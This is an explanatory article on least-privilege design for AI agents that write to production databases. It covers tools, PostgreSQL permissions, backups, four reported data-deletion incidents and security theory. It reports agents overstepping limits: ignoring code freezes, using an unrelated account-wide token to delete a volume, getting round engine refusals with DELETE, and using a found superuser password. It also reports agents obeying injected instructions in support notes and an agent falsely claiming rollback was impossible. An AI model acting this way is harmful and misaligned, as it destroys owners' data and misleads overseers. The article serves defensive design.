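# Least-privilege design for AI agents that write to production databases

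## How an agent's request becomes a committed change

Least-privilege design for database agents limits the damage a wrong action can do when an AI system is connected to live business data. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A production database is the live database a running business or service depends on. Companies now let agents change records in these databases as well as read them, and some agents have deleted production data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes cases in which the data was recovered only from backups or with the provider's help.

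Three principles that predate language models apply to an agent's database writes. Least privilege means giving an identity only the authority that its task requires. A bounded action has a maximum effect that its designers set in advance, for example in rows, money or calls per hour. A change is reversible if somebody with the records and the authority can restore the earlier state. Following a single write from the customer's message to the backup shows where each principle applies.

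### From the customer's message to a tool call

Suppose a small online shop keeps its orders in PostgreSQL, a relational database that programs read and change with SQL statements. The orders table has one row per order, with columns that include the order number, the amount the customer paid and the amount refunded so far. A customer who paid 60 euros for two lamps in order 4127 writes to the support chat that one arrived broken and asks for her money back on it.

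The model receives her message, a list of tools, and its prompt, which is the standing instructions the shop's developers wrote. It can only produce text and has no connection to the database. The text has an effect only because another program reads part of it as a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments.

Many developers offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent this way. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, describes how the program that runs the model asks the server which tools it has. When the model picks one, that program sends the server a request with the tool's name and arguments. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit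 the rate of calls. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to deny any call. Whether a particular server does any of this depends on its developer.

What the developers put on the list of tools settles which architecture they have. With direct SQL access, the model writes the SQL statement that the database executes. Having looked up the order, it sends something like this:

```sql
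UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + 30.00 WHERE order_id = 4127;
```

The alternative is a constrained write operation, a predefined change for which the model supplies only the parameters:

```
refund_order(order_id = 4127, amount = 30.00)
```

A developer wrote the SQL behind `refund_order` in advance, and the tool only fills in the order and the amount. If the agent makes no mistake, this call and the raw SQL call produce the same row. But without its `WHERE` clause, the raw UPDATE would add 30 euros to the refund total of every order in the shop, and a different statement sent the same way could delete the table. One call to `refund_order` can at worst put one wrong refund on one order.

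A tool offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can still accept arbitrary SQL. One of the sample tools in the MCP specification, `execute_sql`, takes a query string as its main input. A server that checks inputs against that definition will accept both a query that issues a refund and one that performs a mass deletion, since both are strings.

In Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL?* (2026), the case for the constrained form rests partly on testing. Developers can test a fixed contract before release. A generated statement does not exist until the moment of use, so they can try examples but never the whole range of what the model might write. The post introduces a Microsoft product, and it worries more about wrong answers to questions than about wrong writes, but the point about testing applies to an UPDATE at least as well. The price of the constrained form is coverage. A customer who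 wants a new delivery address needs a second tool, and somebody has to build it. (There are interfaces between the two, Microsoft's among them, in which the model names a table and some fields and a program composes the SQL.)

### What the database checks

The tool the model called then connects to the database with a credential, typically a user name and password that the developers stored alongside the tool. The engine, the program that executes SQL, can identify only the identity behind the credential, not the customer or the model. In PostgreSQL, that identity is a role.

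At first, only a new table's owner, normally the role that created it, and superusers can use the table, as PostgreSQL's *Privileges* explains. Every other role needs a grant, a recorded permission to do a particular thing to a particular object. The shop can let its agent's role read the orders table and update only the refund column. If the shop instead grants UPDATE on the whole table and then revokes it for the column with the amount paid, the revocation changes nothing, because the table-wide grant still covers that column, as PostgreSQL's *GRANT* points out. A role that may update the refund column may update it in every row unless the shop also sets up row-level security, database rules that decide which rows a given identity may read or change.

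The refund is an example of DML, the statements that change rows (INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE). Statements that change structure (CREATE, ALTER and DROP) are called DDL. The difference matters for permissions because PostgreSQL has no separate privilege that can be granted for dropping or altering a table. Only the table's owner and members of the owning role can do either. An agent whose role owns nothing and belongs to no owning role therefore cannot drop the orders table, whatever SQL the model writes.

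None of this applies to a superuser, who can reach every object regardless of grants. This matters because it is not rare for agents to connect as superusers. When Kaya and colleagues set up nine database engines by following the vendors' quickstart instructions, they ended up connecting as a superuser on most of them, and some required no login at all.

The database then checks its integrity constraints, which are rules about valid data. A sensible one for the shop is that an order's refund total may not exceed the amount paid. PostgreSQL tests this kind of rule, called a CHECK constraint, against each row as a statement writes it, and raises an error if the rule is false. A refund of 90 euros on the 60-euro order therefore fails. The constraint stops the UPDATE with the missing WHERE clause only if at least one order in the table has less than 30 euros left to refund. In that case the whole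 UPDATE fails, because a statement takes effect on all its rows or on none.

PostgreSQL's *Constraints* describes two limits of CHECK constraints that affect refunds. A CHECK passes when its result is unknown, so the database would accept a refund of any size on an order whose paid amount is empty; the shop has to forbid empty values separately. A CHECK also covers only the row that the statement is writing. If the shop stores each refund as a row in a separate table, a CHECK can't add up the earlier refunds, which is a good reason to keep a running total on the order itself. With either design, the shop can't use a constraint to check whether 30 euros was the right refund for a broken lamp.

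### Commit, log and backup

A refund usually takes more than one write. The shop has to change the order's total and add a line to a refund ledger, and its books would be wrong if only one of these happened. A transaction is a group of statements that take effect together or not at all (PostgreSQL's *Transactions*). BEGIN opens it, COMMIT makes its changes permanent, and ROLLBACK discards them. According to Aalto University's course text *Transactions and multi step operations*, PostgreSQL wraps any statement that arrives without a BEGIN in its own transaction. The UPDATE above has no BEGIN, so it becomes permanent as soon as it succeeds, before a person or program can inspect the result and back out.

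The developer of `refund_order` can put both writes between BEGIN and COMMIT once, and every later refund will run them as a single transaction. With direct SQL access, the model has to group the statements each time, which is harder because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no session that ties one call to the next. The MCP specification recommends that a server holding a transaction open between calls give the model an identifier to pass back with each later call. Without something like this, a BEGIN in one call and an UPDATE in the next may not be part of the same transaction.

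What ROLLBACK can undo depends on the database engine. Kaya and colleagues dropped the orders table inside an open transaction and then rolled the transaction back. PostgreSQL restored the table, but in MySQL, which commits automatically before any DDL statement, the table stayed deleted.

After the refund commits, it remains recorded in PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, which keeps every change to the data files, mainly so that the database can repair itself after a crash. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how an operator can restore a backup, a copy of the database from an earlier moment, then replay the log on top of it and stop just before a mistake. Someone has to know when the mistake happened, because the log records mistaken refunds in the same form as correct ones. Someone must also have turned on archiving beforehand, because it is off by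 default, as Kaya and colleagues note. If a payment service has already sent the customer 30 euros, restoring the database will not return the money. The shop would need a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a fresh charge.

### Where the shop can place a limit

The shop can restrict refunds at six points on this path. These points differ in whether the model can get past the restriction just by producing different text.

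| Point | Example in the shop | Can the model's output override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Never refund more than 50 euros" | Yes |
| Tool | `refund_order` rejects amounts above 50 euros | Not through that tool; another tool may reach the same table |
| Proxy, a program between tool and database that inspects each statement | Refuse any UPDATE without a WHERE clause | Sometimes, by phrasing the statement differently |
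| Role | Permission to update the refund column only | No, unless the model gets hold of a stronger credential |
| Constraint | Refund total may not exceed amount paid | No, unless the role owns the table and can drop the rule |
| Recovery layer | Backup and log under a separate account | No, unless the agent's credential can also delete the backup |

A prompt is input to the model, just as the customer's message is, and nothing outside the model enforces it. In the three incidents Kaya and colleagues review, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived each time in a layer the agent could not reach.

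Like a role, the proxy runs outside the model, but it often relies on a denylist, blocking statements that match listed dangerous patterns. A model with direct SQL access writes the statements that the proxy checks. For example, a rule that requires a WHERE clause allows `WHERE order_id > 0`, which matches every order in the shop.

The measures in the table prevent bad changes, except for the backup in the last row, which determines how long a bad change lasts.

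### Four ways a write goes wrong

A change that nobody wanted can still pass every permission check and constraint. Kaya and colleagues built a synthetic shop, with production data and a separate staging area for tests, and gave agents ordinary-sounding tasks that contained hazards. The models were small, mostly with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the rates below are weak evidence of how a leading commercial model would behave. The experiment does show that each kind of failure occurs, and how.

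Some requests are ambiguous. "Refund the lamp order" could mean one lamp or both, and an agent that does not ask has to choose. In one of the tasks, the user listed the five tables the application needs and told the agent to remove anything else from production. The list left out the backup copy of the orders table. Protected rows were gone after 81 to 83 percent of the trials on PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite, mostly because the agent did what the sentence literally asked. A permission system cannot correct such a request, but withholding DROP can stop the agent from carrying it out by dropping the table.

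In a model mistake, the request is clear but the write does not match it. Examples include the forgotten WHERE clause and a refund to order 4172 instead of 4127. In trials on Valkey, a key-value store with numbered databases, the agents' instructions identified production as database 0 and staging as database 1. When asked to delete certain staging customers, the agents deleted production customers in 24 of 72 trials. Both deletions are ordinary statements, and a role with write access to both databases can execute either.

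Another risk is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. For example, a customer of the shop could write in the delivery notes that support assistants must also refund her previous order. In the experiment, the user asked only for a summary of recent support notes, but one note contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders first and not mention it. On the four engines where the agents worked in SQL and regularly reached the note, they obeyed it in 35 to 48 percent of the trials in which they read it. Summarising notes requires no write access, and with a read-only role the agents could not have deleted the orders.

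The fourth source is a workaround after a refusal. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends passing a tool's errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This helps when the model has put a date in the wrong format, but the same loop runs when the error comes from a deliberate limit. When told to free disk space, some agents tried to drop a table or to empty it all at once with TRUNCATE. When the engine refused, they removed rows from the same table with DELETE, which their role allowed. Kaya and colleagues counted this in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Other agents responded to a refusal by guessing at administrator accounts, and a few found a superuser's password in an application table and used it.

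The refund tool has the same weakness. If `refund_order` rejects anything above 50 euros and the customer wants all 60 back, an agent can call it twice with 30. Each call is under the cap, and the constraint allows both because the total does not exceed what she paid. To enforce the 50-euro limit, the shop has to apply its cap to the running total of refunds on the order, somewhere the model cannot change it.

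## Incident reports of agents deleting production data

Four widely reported deletions between July 2025 and July 2026 involved coding agents, which write software and run commands for a developer. Unlike the agent in the shop, they were not issuing refunds or talking to customers. Each could reach a live database, sometimes without the owner knowing. Much of the public information comes from posts that the people involved wrote soon afterwards, so the accounts are detailed but partisan.

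### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building a web app with the AI agent on Replit, a platform for writing, hosting and running software. He wanted a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a University of Alicante blog. The agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

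Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so nothing in production was supposed to change. The agent also had a standing instruction, which SFist (2025) quotes, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Earlier freezes had also failed, and Lemkin complained in a post on X, which Geeks Around Globe reproduces, that the agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes". The freeze seems to have existed only as text in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised afterwards to build a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code.

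Fortune does not mention Lemkin handing over a password or key, or give the command that deleted the data. The app, the database and the agent all ran on Replit, so the agent probably used access that came with the platform. Masad wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically and worked on its rollback system.

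When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent said a rollback would not work. He recovered the data by hand. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

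Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he recounts using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 26 February 2026 to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), where the course platform already ran. The agent advised him to keep the two sites' infrastructure separate, but he combined them to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

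The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates, changes and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform uses a state file to list the resources it manages, and Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the production systems and began building new ones. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run, and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

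While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across so that it could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, since removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner than deleting them one by one. Grigorev saw the announcement and let the command run because it sounded logical. It would have been reasonable with the newer state file, but with the old one in place, the command deleted the production database, the private network and the load balancers.

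He does not describe the AWS credential, but it evidently had permission to delete the database and its automatic snapshots, which also disappeared from his console. He paid for a higher support tier, which adds about 10 percent to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot that he could not see. The restored database was ready about 24 hours after the deletion, and one of its tables had 1,943,200 rows.

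Grigorev mentions no change by AWS. His changes include backups that Terraform does not manage, a nightly job that restores a backup and queries it, and deletion protection on the database. He notes that anyone can still switch off deletion protection from the command line. An agent with the same AWS access could presumably do so too. As a stricter change, he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he reads each plan and runs it himself.

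### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted its database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, is the company's fullest account. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing routine work in the staging environment when it hit a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

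The agent needed an API token, a string that authorises requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorised deleting volumes. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request with a volume's identifier. In nine seconds, the request deleted the production database and the backups Crane could see.

`volumeDelete` has the form of a constrained write operation, with the volume's identifier as its parameter, except that it acts on a disk instead of rows. Restricting an agent to predefined operations protects a database only if the list excludes disastrous operations or the credential cannot call them.

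Crane believes the agent broke explicit safety rules, two of which it quoted to him afterwards. One was never to guess. The other forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, the git rule does not cover a request to a hosting company, though most people would infer that it applies to other destructive actions too.

Crane also writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already get tokens for one workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating it did not make the choice of scope obvious. Crane seems to be wrong about environments, but he has a point about operations,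 because only one of the options Abdelwahab lists, the login route for third-party apps, comes with permissions for particular actions. Even a token limited to one environment would presumably have had to cover production, including its volumes, to manage production domains.

Reports also conflict on whether PocketOS lost its data for good. When Crane posted, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. He had restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. TechSpot accordingly described PocketOS as rebuilding what it could by hand. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, and TechRadar credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper,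 with helping to restore the data within an hour. That hour must have started when Cooper stepped in, since Crane was still waiting more than 30 hours after the deletion.

Railway has an interest in reporting a recovery, but nothing in Crane's post contradicts it, because he wrote before the recovery. PocketOS most likely had more than a day of serious disruption and then got its database back. Incident records still give the earlier account. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries, and the summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". The monitor's entry on DataTalks.Club, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), describes a total loss, although Grigorev's own post reports a full restoration. A count of permanent losses based on these summaries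 would be too high.

Abdelwahab does not say which backups Railway used to recover the data. He describes "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site regardless of what the customer has configured, and he writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane could not have restored either kind himself.

Customers could not count on such a rescue. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for any surviving copy of a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applies only to deletions in the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to the API and delayed the deletion of backups. In sungkhum's forum thread about the incident, one customer called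 the scope of the existing tokens "pretty dangerous". Abdelwahab promises to revisit how customers choose a token's scope.

### Claude Opus 5, Prisma and Supabase, July 2026

In late July 2026, a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website within ten minutes. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"; Antipov, 2026), the developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. The agent had a direct connection to the live database on Supabase, a hosting service for PostgreSQL, and permission to run commands and repair the schema (the database's structure) on its own.

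To repair the schema, the agent used Prisma, a toolkit that stores structural changes in files called migrations. To work out what structure these files produce, Prisma wipes a disposable "shadow" database and replays them there. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema, and gave the live database's address as the shadow. Prisma wiped all 22 tables in the live database and started rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared altogether because the old migrations did not include them.

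The credential was a connection string, a single line that holds a database's address, user name and password. It logged in as a role that could evidently drop every table. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) notes that the developer had granted the agent production access, and neither it nor Antipov mentions an instruction that the agent disregarded. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the main and the shadow database. The command shows no such warning, because it normally wipes the shadow database.

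Backups saved some of the data, and the developer rebuilt much of the rest from other sources. Two days after the incident, Will Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) presented Prisma 8, which compares two versions of the schema offline and needs no shadow database. Prisma almost certainly began this redesign before the incident. The post uses the incident as a reason to upgrade and can fairly be read as marketing, but the change does remove the option that the agent set incorrectly.

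### Credentials and backups within the agent's reach

| | Replit and SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS and Railway | Opus 5 and Supabase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build a front end for a contacts database | Move another website to AWS | Routine work in staging | Rework comparison pages, repair the schema |
| Credential and scope | Probably the platform's own access; no separate credential reported | AWS access that could delete servers and snapshots | Account-wide token from an unrelated file | Connection string with power to drop all tables |
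| Action | Deleted live data; Fortune gives no command | `terraform destroy` with the old state file | One `volumeDelete` request | `prisma migrate diff` with the live database as shadow |
| Instruction that failed | Code freeze; show changes first | Delete only the new duplicates | Never guess; no destructive git commands unless asked | None reported |
| Backups | Data recoverable, though the agent denied it | Snapshots vanished from the console | Newest copy Crane could use was three months old | Covered part of the data |
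| Recovery | Lemkin, by hand | AWS, from a snapshot hidden from the customer, in about 24 hours | Railway, after more than 30 hours | Developer, partly from backups and partly by rebuilding |
| Provider's change | Separate development and production databases, rollback improvements, planning mode | None mentioned | 48-hour delay on API deletions | No shadow database in Prisma 8, though not in response |

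Database permissions would not have prevented the deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, because neither deletion went through the database engine. They went through Terraform and Railway's API, which act on the server and disk beneath it. Even if Grigorev had given his agent a read-only database role, `terraform destroy` would still have removed the database server.

The Replit incident is harder to classify. If the agent deleted the data through an ordinary database login, a narrower role might have blocked it. But the agent's access apparently came with the platform, so Replit would have had to make the agent use that role. Grants that Lemkin set up himself would not have been enough if the agent could bypass them.

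The Supabase deletion did go through the database. Prisma generated the SQL and ran it under the role in the connection string. A role that owned none of the tables could not have dropped them, but it also could not have repaired the schema, which was part of the job. For schema repairs, it is sensible to give the agent a separate copy of the database, where it may own everything, and no connection string for the live one.

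In the three cases where the command is known, the model wrote a Terraform command, an API request and a Prisma command with a wrong address, rather than the destructive SQL itself. A filter on SQL written by the model would have had nothing to inspect. A proxy in front of the Supabase database could have intercepted Prisma's statements, but not the requests to AWS or Railway.

Least privilege for an agent that runs commands therefore has to cover every credential the agent can find on the machine, and its owner may not know about all of them. Crane did not know what his token could do. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a separate deletion in which the agent did not look for production credentials, but its session loaded them from a settings file. Without that file, the same Prisma command would have run against a harmless local database. Madden describes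 another agent that dropped 87 tables after a request about a single field, again because a settings file pointed at production.

At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, one command deleted the data and removed the customer's access to recent backups. Both recovered their data from copies that only the provider could reach, which neither founder knew existed until support staff found them. A company can arrange this protection deliberately by keeping a backup under an account whose credentials the agent never has. Grigorev's new backups are a step in that direction, though he does not mention moving them to a separate account.

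### The agents' own explanations

Much of the press coverage focused on what the agents wrote afterwards. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed failings that included guessing instead of checking and acting without being asked. Crane presents this list as the agent's on-the-record statement.

A language model generates an explanation like this the way it generates all its output, by continuing the text it is given. That text usually includes the agent's earlier commands and their results, so the model may well describe those correctly. But the explanation is not a record of the reasoning that led to the deletion. When an angry user asks for reasons after a disaster, a confession is a likely continuation, accurate or not. Futurism warned at the time that Crane's account was not wholly reliable because it leaned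 heavily on the model's self-diagnosis.

In the PocketOS incident, the agent's deletion request is better evidence than its later confession. The agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, but one of the two rules it quoted was about git commands, and it had deleted the volume with a request to Railway. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This may be true, and it would explain a lot, but nothing Crane published can confirm it. Crane and Railway published the same `volumeDelete` call, which establishes what happened whatever the agent later wrote about its motives.

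Some statements by agents are easy to check. The Opus 5 agent told its user that the database was destroyed, which could be checked by looking at the tables. Lemkin could test the claim that rollback was impossible, and it was wrong. There is no similar test for an agent's statement that it "panicked". Measuring how often agents misreport their own damage would take experiments.

Wisp's staff had firmer evidence and could rule out the automated release process without questioning a model. They read every database-related file in that process and found only two Prisma commands, both safe. One of them would have left rows in a table that records migrations if it had run successfully, and the state of the database did not fit that.

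### No rates, and no agreement on causes

We can't tell from these reports how often agents delete production data. People rarely post about the times an agent ran Terraform or Prisma against a live system and nothing went wrong, and some deletions presumably never become public. The developer in the Supabase case wrote that weaker models had worked on the same project and never wiped the database. This is weak evidence that Opus 5 is more dangerous, because it compares one wipe with an unknown number of sessions, perhaps with different permissions.

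The reports also differ on who or what was at fault. Grigorev blames himself for delegating too much, and Tom's Hardware agrees that he supervised the agent poorly. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and had already contacted lawyers when he wrote. In a post advertising a tool, Madden argues that deletions like these are failures of tools. They could all be right, since each deletion needed several things to go wrong together. Nobody reran the events with just one of those things changed, so we can't tell from the reports which safeguard would have helped most.

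Further coverage adds less information than it seems to. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for the Supabase case: the developer's Reddit post and two later write-ups of the same event.

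## What security and database theory recommend

Nobody can rerun the incidents with one safeguard changed, so the case for particular safeguards has to rest partly on theory. Three texts published between 1975 and 1988 contain most of the ideas now applied to agents. Their arguments are based on how programs and businesses fail in general, not on language models.

### Least privilege, defaults and mediation

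Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles drawn from experience, since nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. The paper presents them as warnings that a design needs another look, rather than as absolute rules.

Least privilege is the sixth of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. This applies even without an attacker, so it covers an agent that mixes up two order numbers as well as one that obeys an injected instruction. Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that if few programs hold a privilege, there are few to audit when somebody misuses it. For example, if only a shop's refund tool can change refund totals, its staff can start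 with that tool when the totals are wrong.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until someone grants it. This makes mistakes in its permissions easier to notice. If the shop forgets to grant its agent UPDATE on the refund column, the first refund fails and somebody complains. If the shop relies on a denylist and forgets to list TRUNCATE, nobody notices until an agent empties a table. This is a strong argument against relying on denylists, even if the model never tries to rephrase a forbidden statement.

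Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority, including during recovery and maintenance. Database permissions alone don't achieve this, since they did not cover the deletions made through Terraform and Railway's API. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, but an agent's role does not identify the customer whose request led to an UPDATE.

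Another of the eight principles, psychological acceptability, also applies to PocketOS. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to make mistakes when protection settings did not match their idea of what they were protecting. Crane thought his token was for web domains, but Railway accepted it for the whole account.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits what a program can do, but the program may still use its permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory and had permission to write anywhere in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to write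 there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

Permission to write only to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have named the statistics file. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, with no way to indicate which it meant to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. The conditions for opening a file contained fourteen ANDs and ORs when Hardy last wrote them down.

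His solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file, and so can't give one to the compiler.

The shop's agent has the same problem as the compiler. Its role can refund any order, but the customer is entitled to claim only on her own. An order number in a chat message, like the file name at Tymshare, identifies something without showing that the writer has any right to it. In a capability design, the shop's software would give the refund tool a reference to order 4127 when the customer signs in. The model could request a refund on that reference, but it could not reach anyone else's order by typing a different number.

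Tymshare's compiler did what its programmers wrote, but a language model can also follow instructions in the text it processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls such systems an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology does not distinguish between instructions and data. If the model could choose which authority to use, as the compiler could after Tymshare's change, an injected instruction might cause it to choose the wrong one, so ordinary code has to make that choice.

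Capabilities do not remove the problem entirely. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) relates freedom from these attacks to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input must not influence trusted data. A support agent cannot fully meet that requirement, because the customer's complaint is supposed to influence the refund. A dishonest customer who can access only her own order can still claim that an intact lamp arrived broken.

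### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Clark and Wilson (1987) argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that military security is mostly about who may read what, while businesses worry more about fraud and error in their accounts. The paper prompted a workshop on data integrity that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

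In their model, users can change protected data only by running procedures that someone has certified. The table lists the parts of the model in the order the shop would set them up.

| Part of the model | With `refund_order` | With direct SQL access |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data items, the records to protect | Orders table and refund ledger | The same tables |
| Integrity verification procedure, a check that the records are valid | Confirm that the ledger adds up to the refund totals | The same check |
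| Transformation procedure, certified to turn valid records into valid records | `refund_order`, which updates both tables together | Whatever statement the model writes, which nobody has certified |
| Permitted combinations of user, procedure and data | The support agent may run `refund_order` on these two tables | The role may update the tables, by any statement |
| Append-only log that allows reconstruction of each change | `refund_order` always records caller, order and amount | Complete only if the shop logs changes separately |
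| Separation of certifying from running | The developer who approves `refund_order` cannot issue refunds, and the agent cannot alter it | The model both composes each change and runs it |
| Unconstrained data items, input that nobody vouches for | The customer's message and the parameters the model takes from it | The message and the entire statement |

The guarantee works by induction. If the records are valid at the start and each procedure keeps valid records valid, they are still valid after any number of calls in any order, provided that simultaneous calls do not interfere with each other. The shop therefore has to make sure `refund_order` is correct and close every other route to the tables, but it doesn't have to predict which calls the model will make. Certifying a procedure is slow manual work that the shop has to repeat whenever a developer changes the code, but with direct SQL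 access there is no fixed procedure to certify.

The mapping does not ensure that the parameters are correct. Clark and Wilson require a procedure that takes unverified input to either make a valid change or reject the input, whatever its value. `refund_order` can meet this requirement by rejecting negative amounts, orders that do not exist and refunds above the amount paid. But a change is valid if the records are consistent with each other afterwards. A 30-euro refund on order 4172 can therefore be valid even if it was meant for order 4127 and the lamps in order 4172 arrived in perfect condition.

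The same gap appears in the comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a command. Developers can properly prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the values separately from the SQL, according to The Record's coverage of the NCSC's advice. A constrained write operation gives the shop similar protection because nothing the customer types can turn a refund into a DELETE, but her text can still determine the order number and the amount.

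Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duty to keep records consistent with the real world. In their purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise payment. A false payment then requires collusion, and an honest mistake tends to show up because the records disagree. An agent that handles a refund for a broken lamp from start to finish reads the complaint, accepts that the lamp is broken, chooses the amount and calls the refund tool itself. Its only evidence may be a message from the person who wants the money.

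Putting the model inside the certified procedure would not help, because someone would have to certify that it picks the right refund for every message a customer could write. A second model that approves the first one's refunds is useful mainly if it has different evidence. When both read the same message, the same lie or injected instruction may mislead both. The shop would do better to have `refund_order` reject any refund that lacks a supporting record the customer cannot write, such as the warehouse's entry for the returned lamp.

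### A ceiling on the loss

Since the model will sometimes choose wrong parameters, the shop needs to know how much they can cost. Suppose that each call can refund at most *c* dollars, that the agent can make at most *r* calls per hour, and that *T* hours pass between the first bad call and the moment somebody stops the agent. It can make at most *r* × *T* calls in that time, each costing at most *c*, so:

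```
loss ≤ c × r × T
```

With hypothetical limits of 100 dollars per call and 20 calls per hour, the ceiling over 3 hours is 6,000 dollars. Reaching it would take 60 wrong calls, each for the maximum amount. If the agent instead has unrestricted UPDATE on a table of 50,000 orders averaging 80 dollars, one statement can mark every order as refunded, affecting 4 million dollars' worth of orders. The rate limit wouldn't prevent this, because the agent needs only one call.

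The two totals are not quite comparable, because the 6,000 dollars has left the business, while the 4 million is the value of the orders whose records changed. If the shop restores the table before it pays anyone, it may lose very little. A predefined operation can also cause a large loss, as Railway's `volumeDelete` did.

The ceiling holds only if the tool checks the count and raises it atomically, in one indivisible step. Suppose the agent has made 19 of its 20 calls and sends 30 more at once. If each call first reads the counter and only later updates it, all 30 may read 19 and go ahead. The agent will then have made 49 calls and could have paid out 4,900 dollars in an hour instead of 2,000. The tool can prevent this with a single statement that raises the counter only if it is still below 20.

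The ceiling also depends on how the shop defines an hour. If the counter resets on the hour, an agent that starts misbehaving at 9:59 and is stopped at 12:59 can use four hourly allowances in three hours, which raises the ceiling to 8,000 dollars. A limit of 20 calls in *any* 60 minutes avoids this.

The limit also has to apply per identity instead of per session. If each new chat starts with a fresh allowance, a dishonest customer can raise the ceiling to 60,000 dollars by opening ten chats, and she can open as many as she likes. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal, the entity that receives permissions, as "the unit of accountability" in a computer system. The system should therefore keep a running total for each principal, which works as long as the agent cannot create new identities for itself. A company with ten agents under ten identities could still lose 60,000 dollars unless it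 also sets a combined limit.

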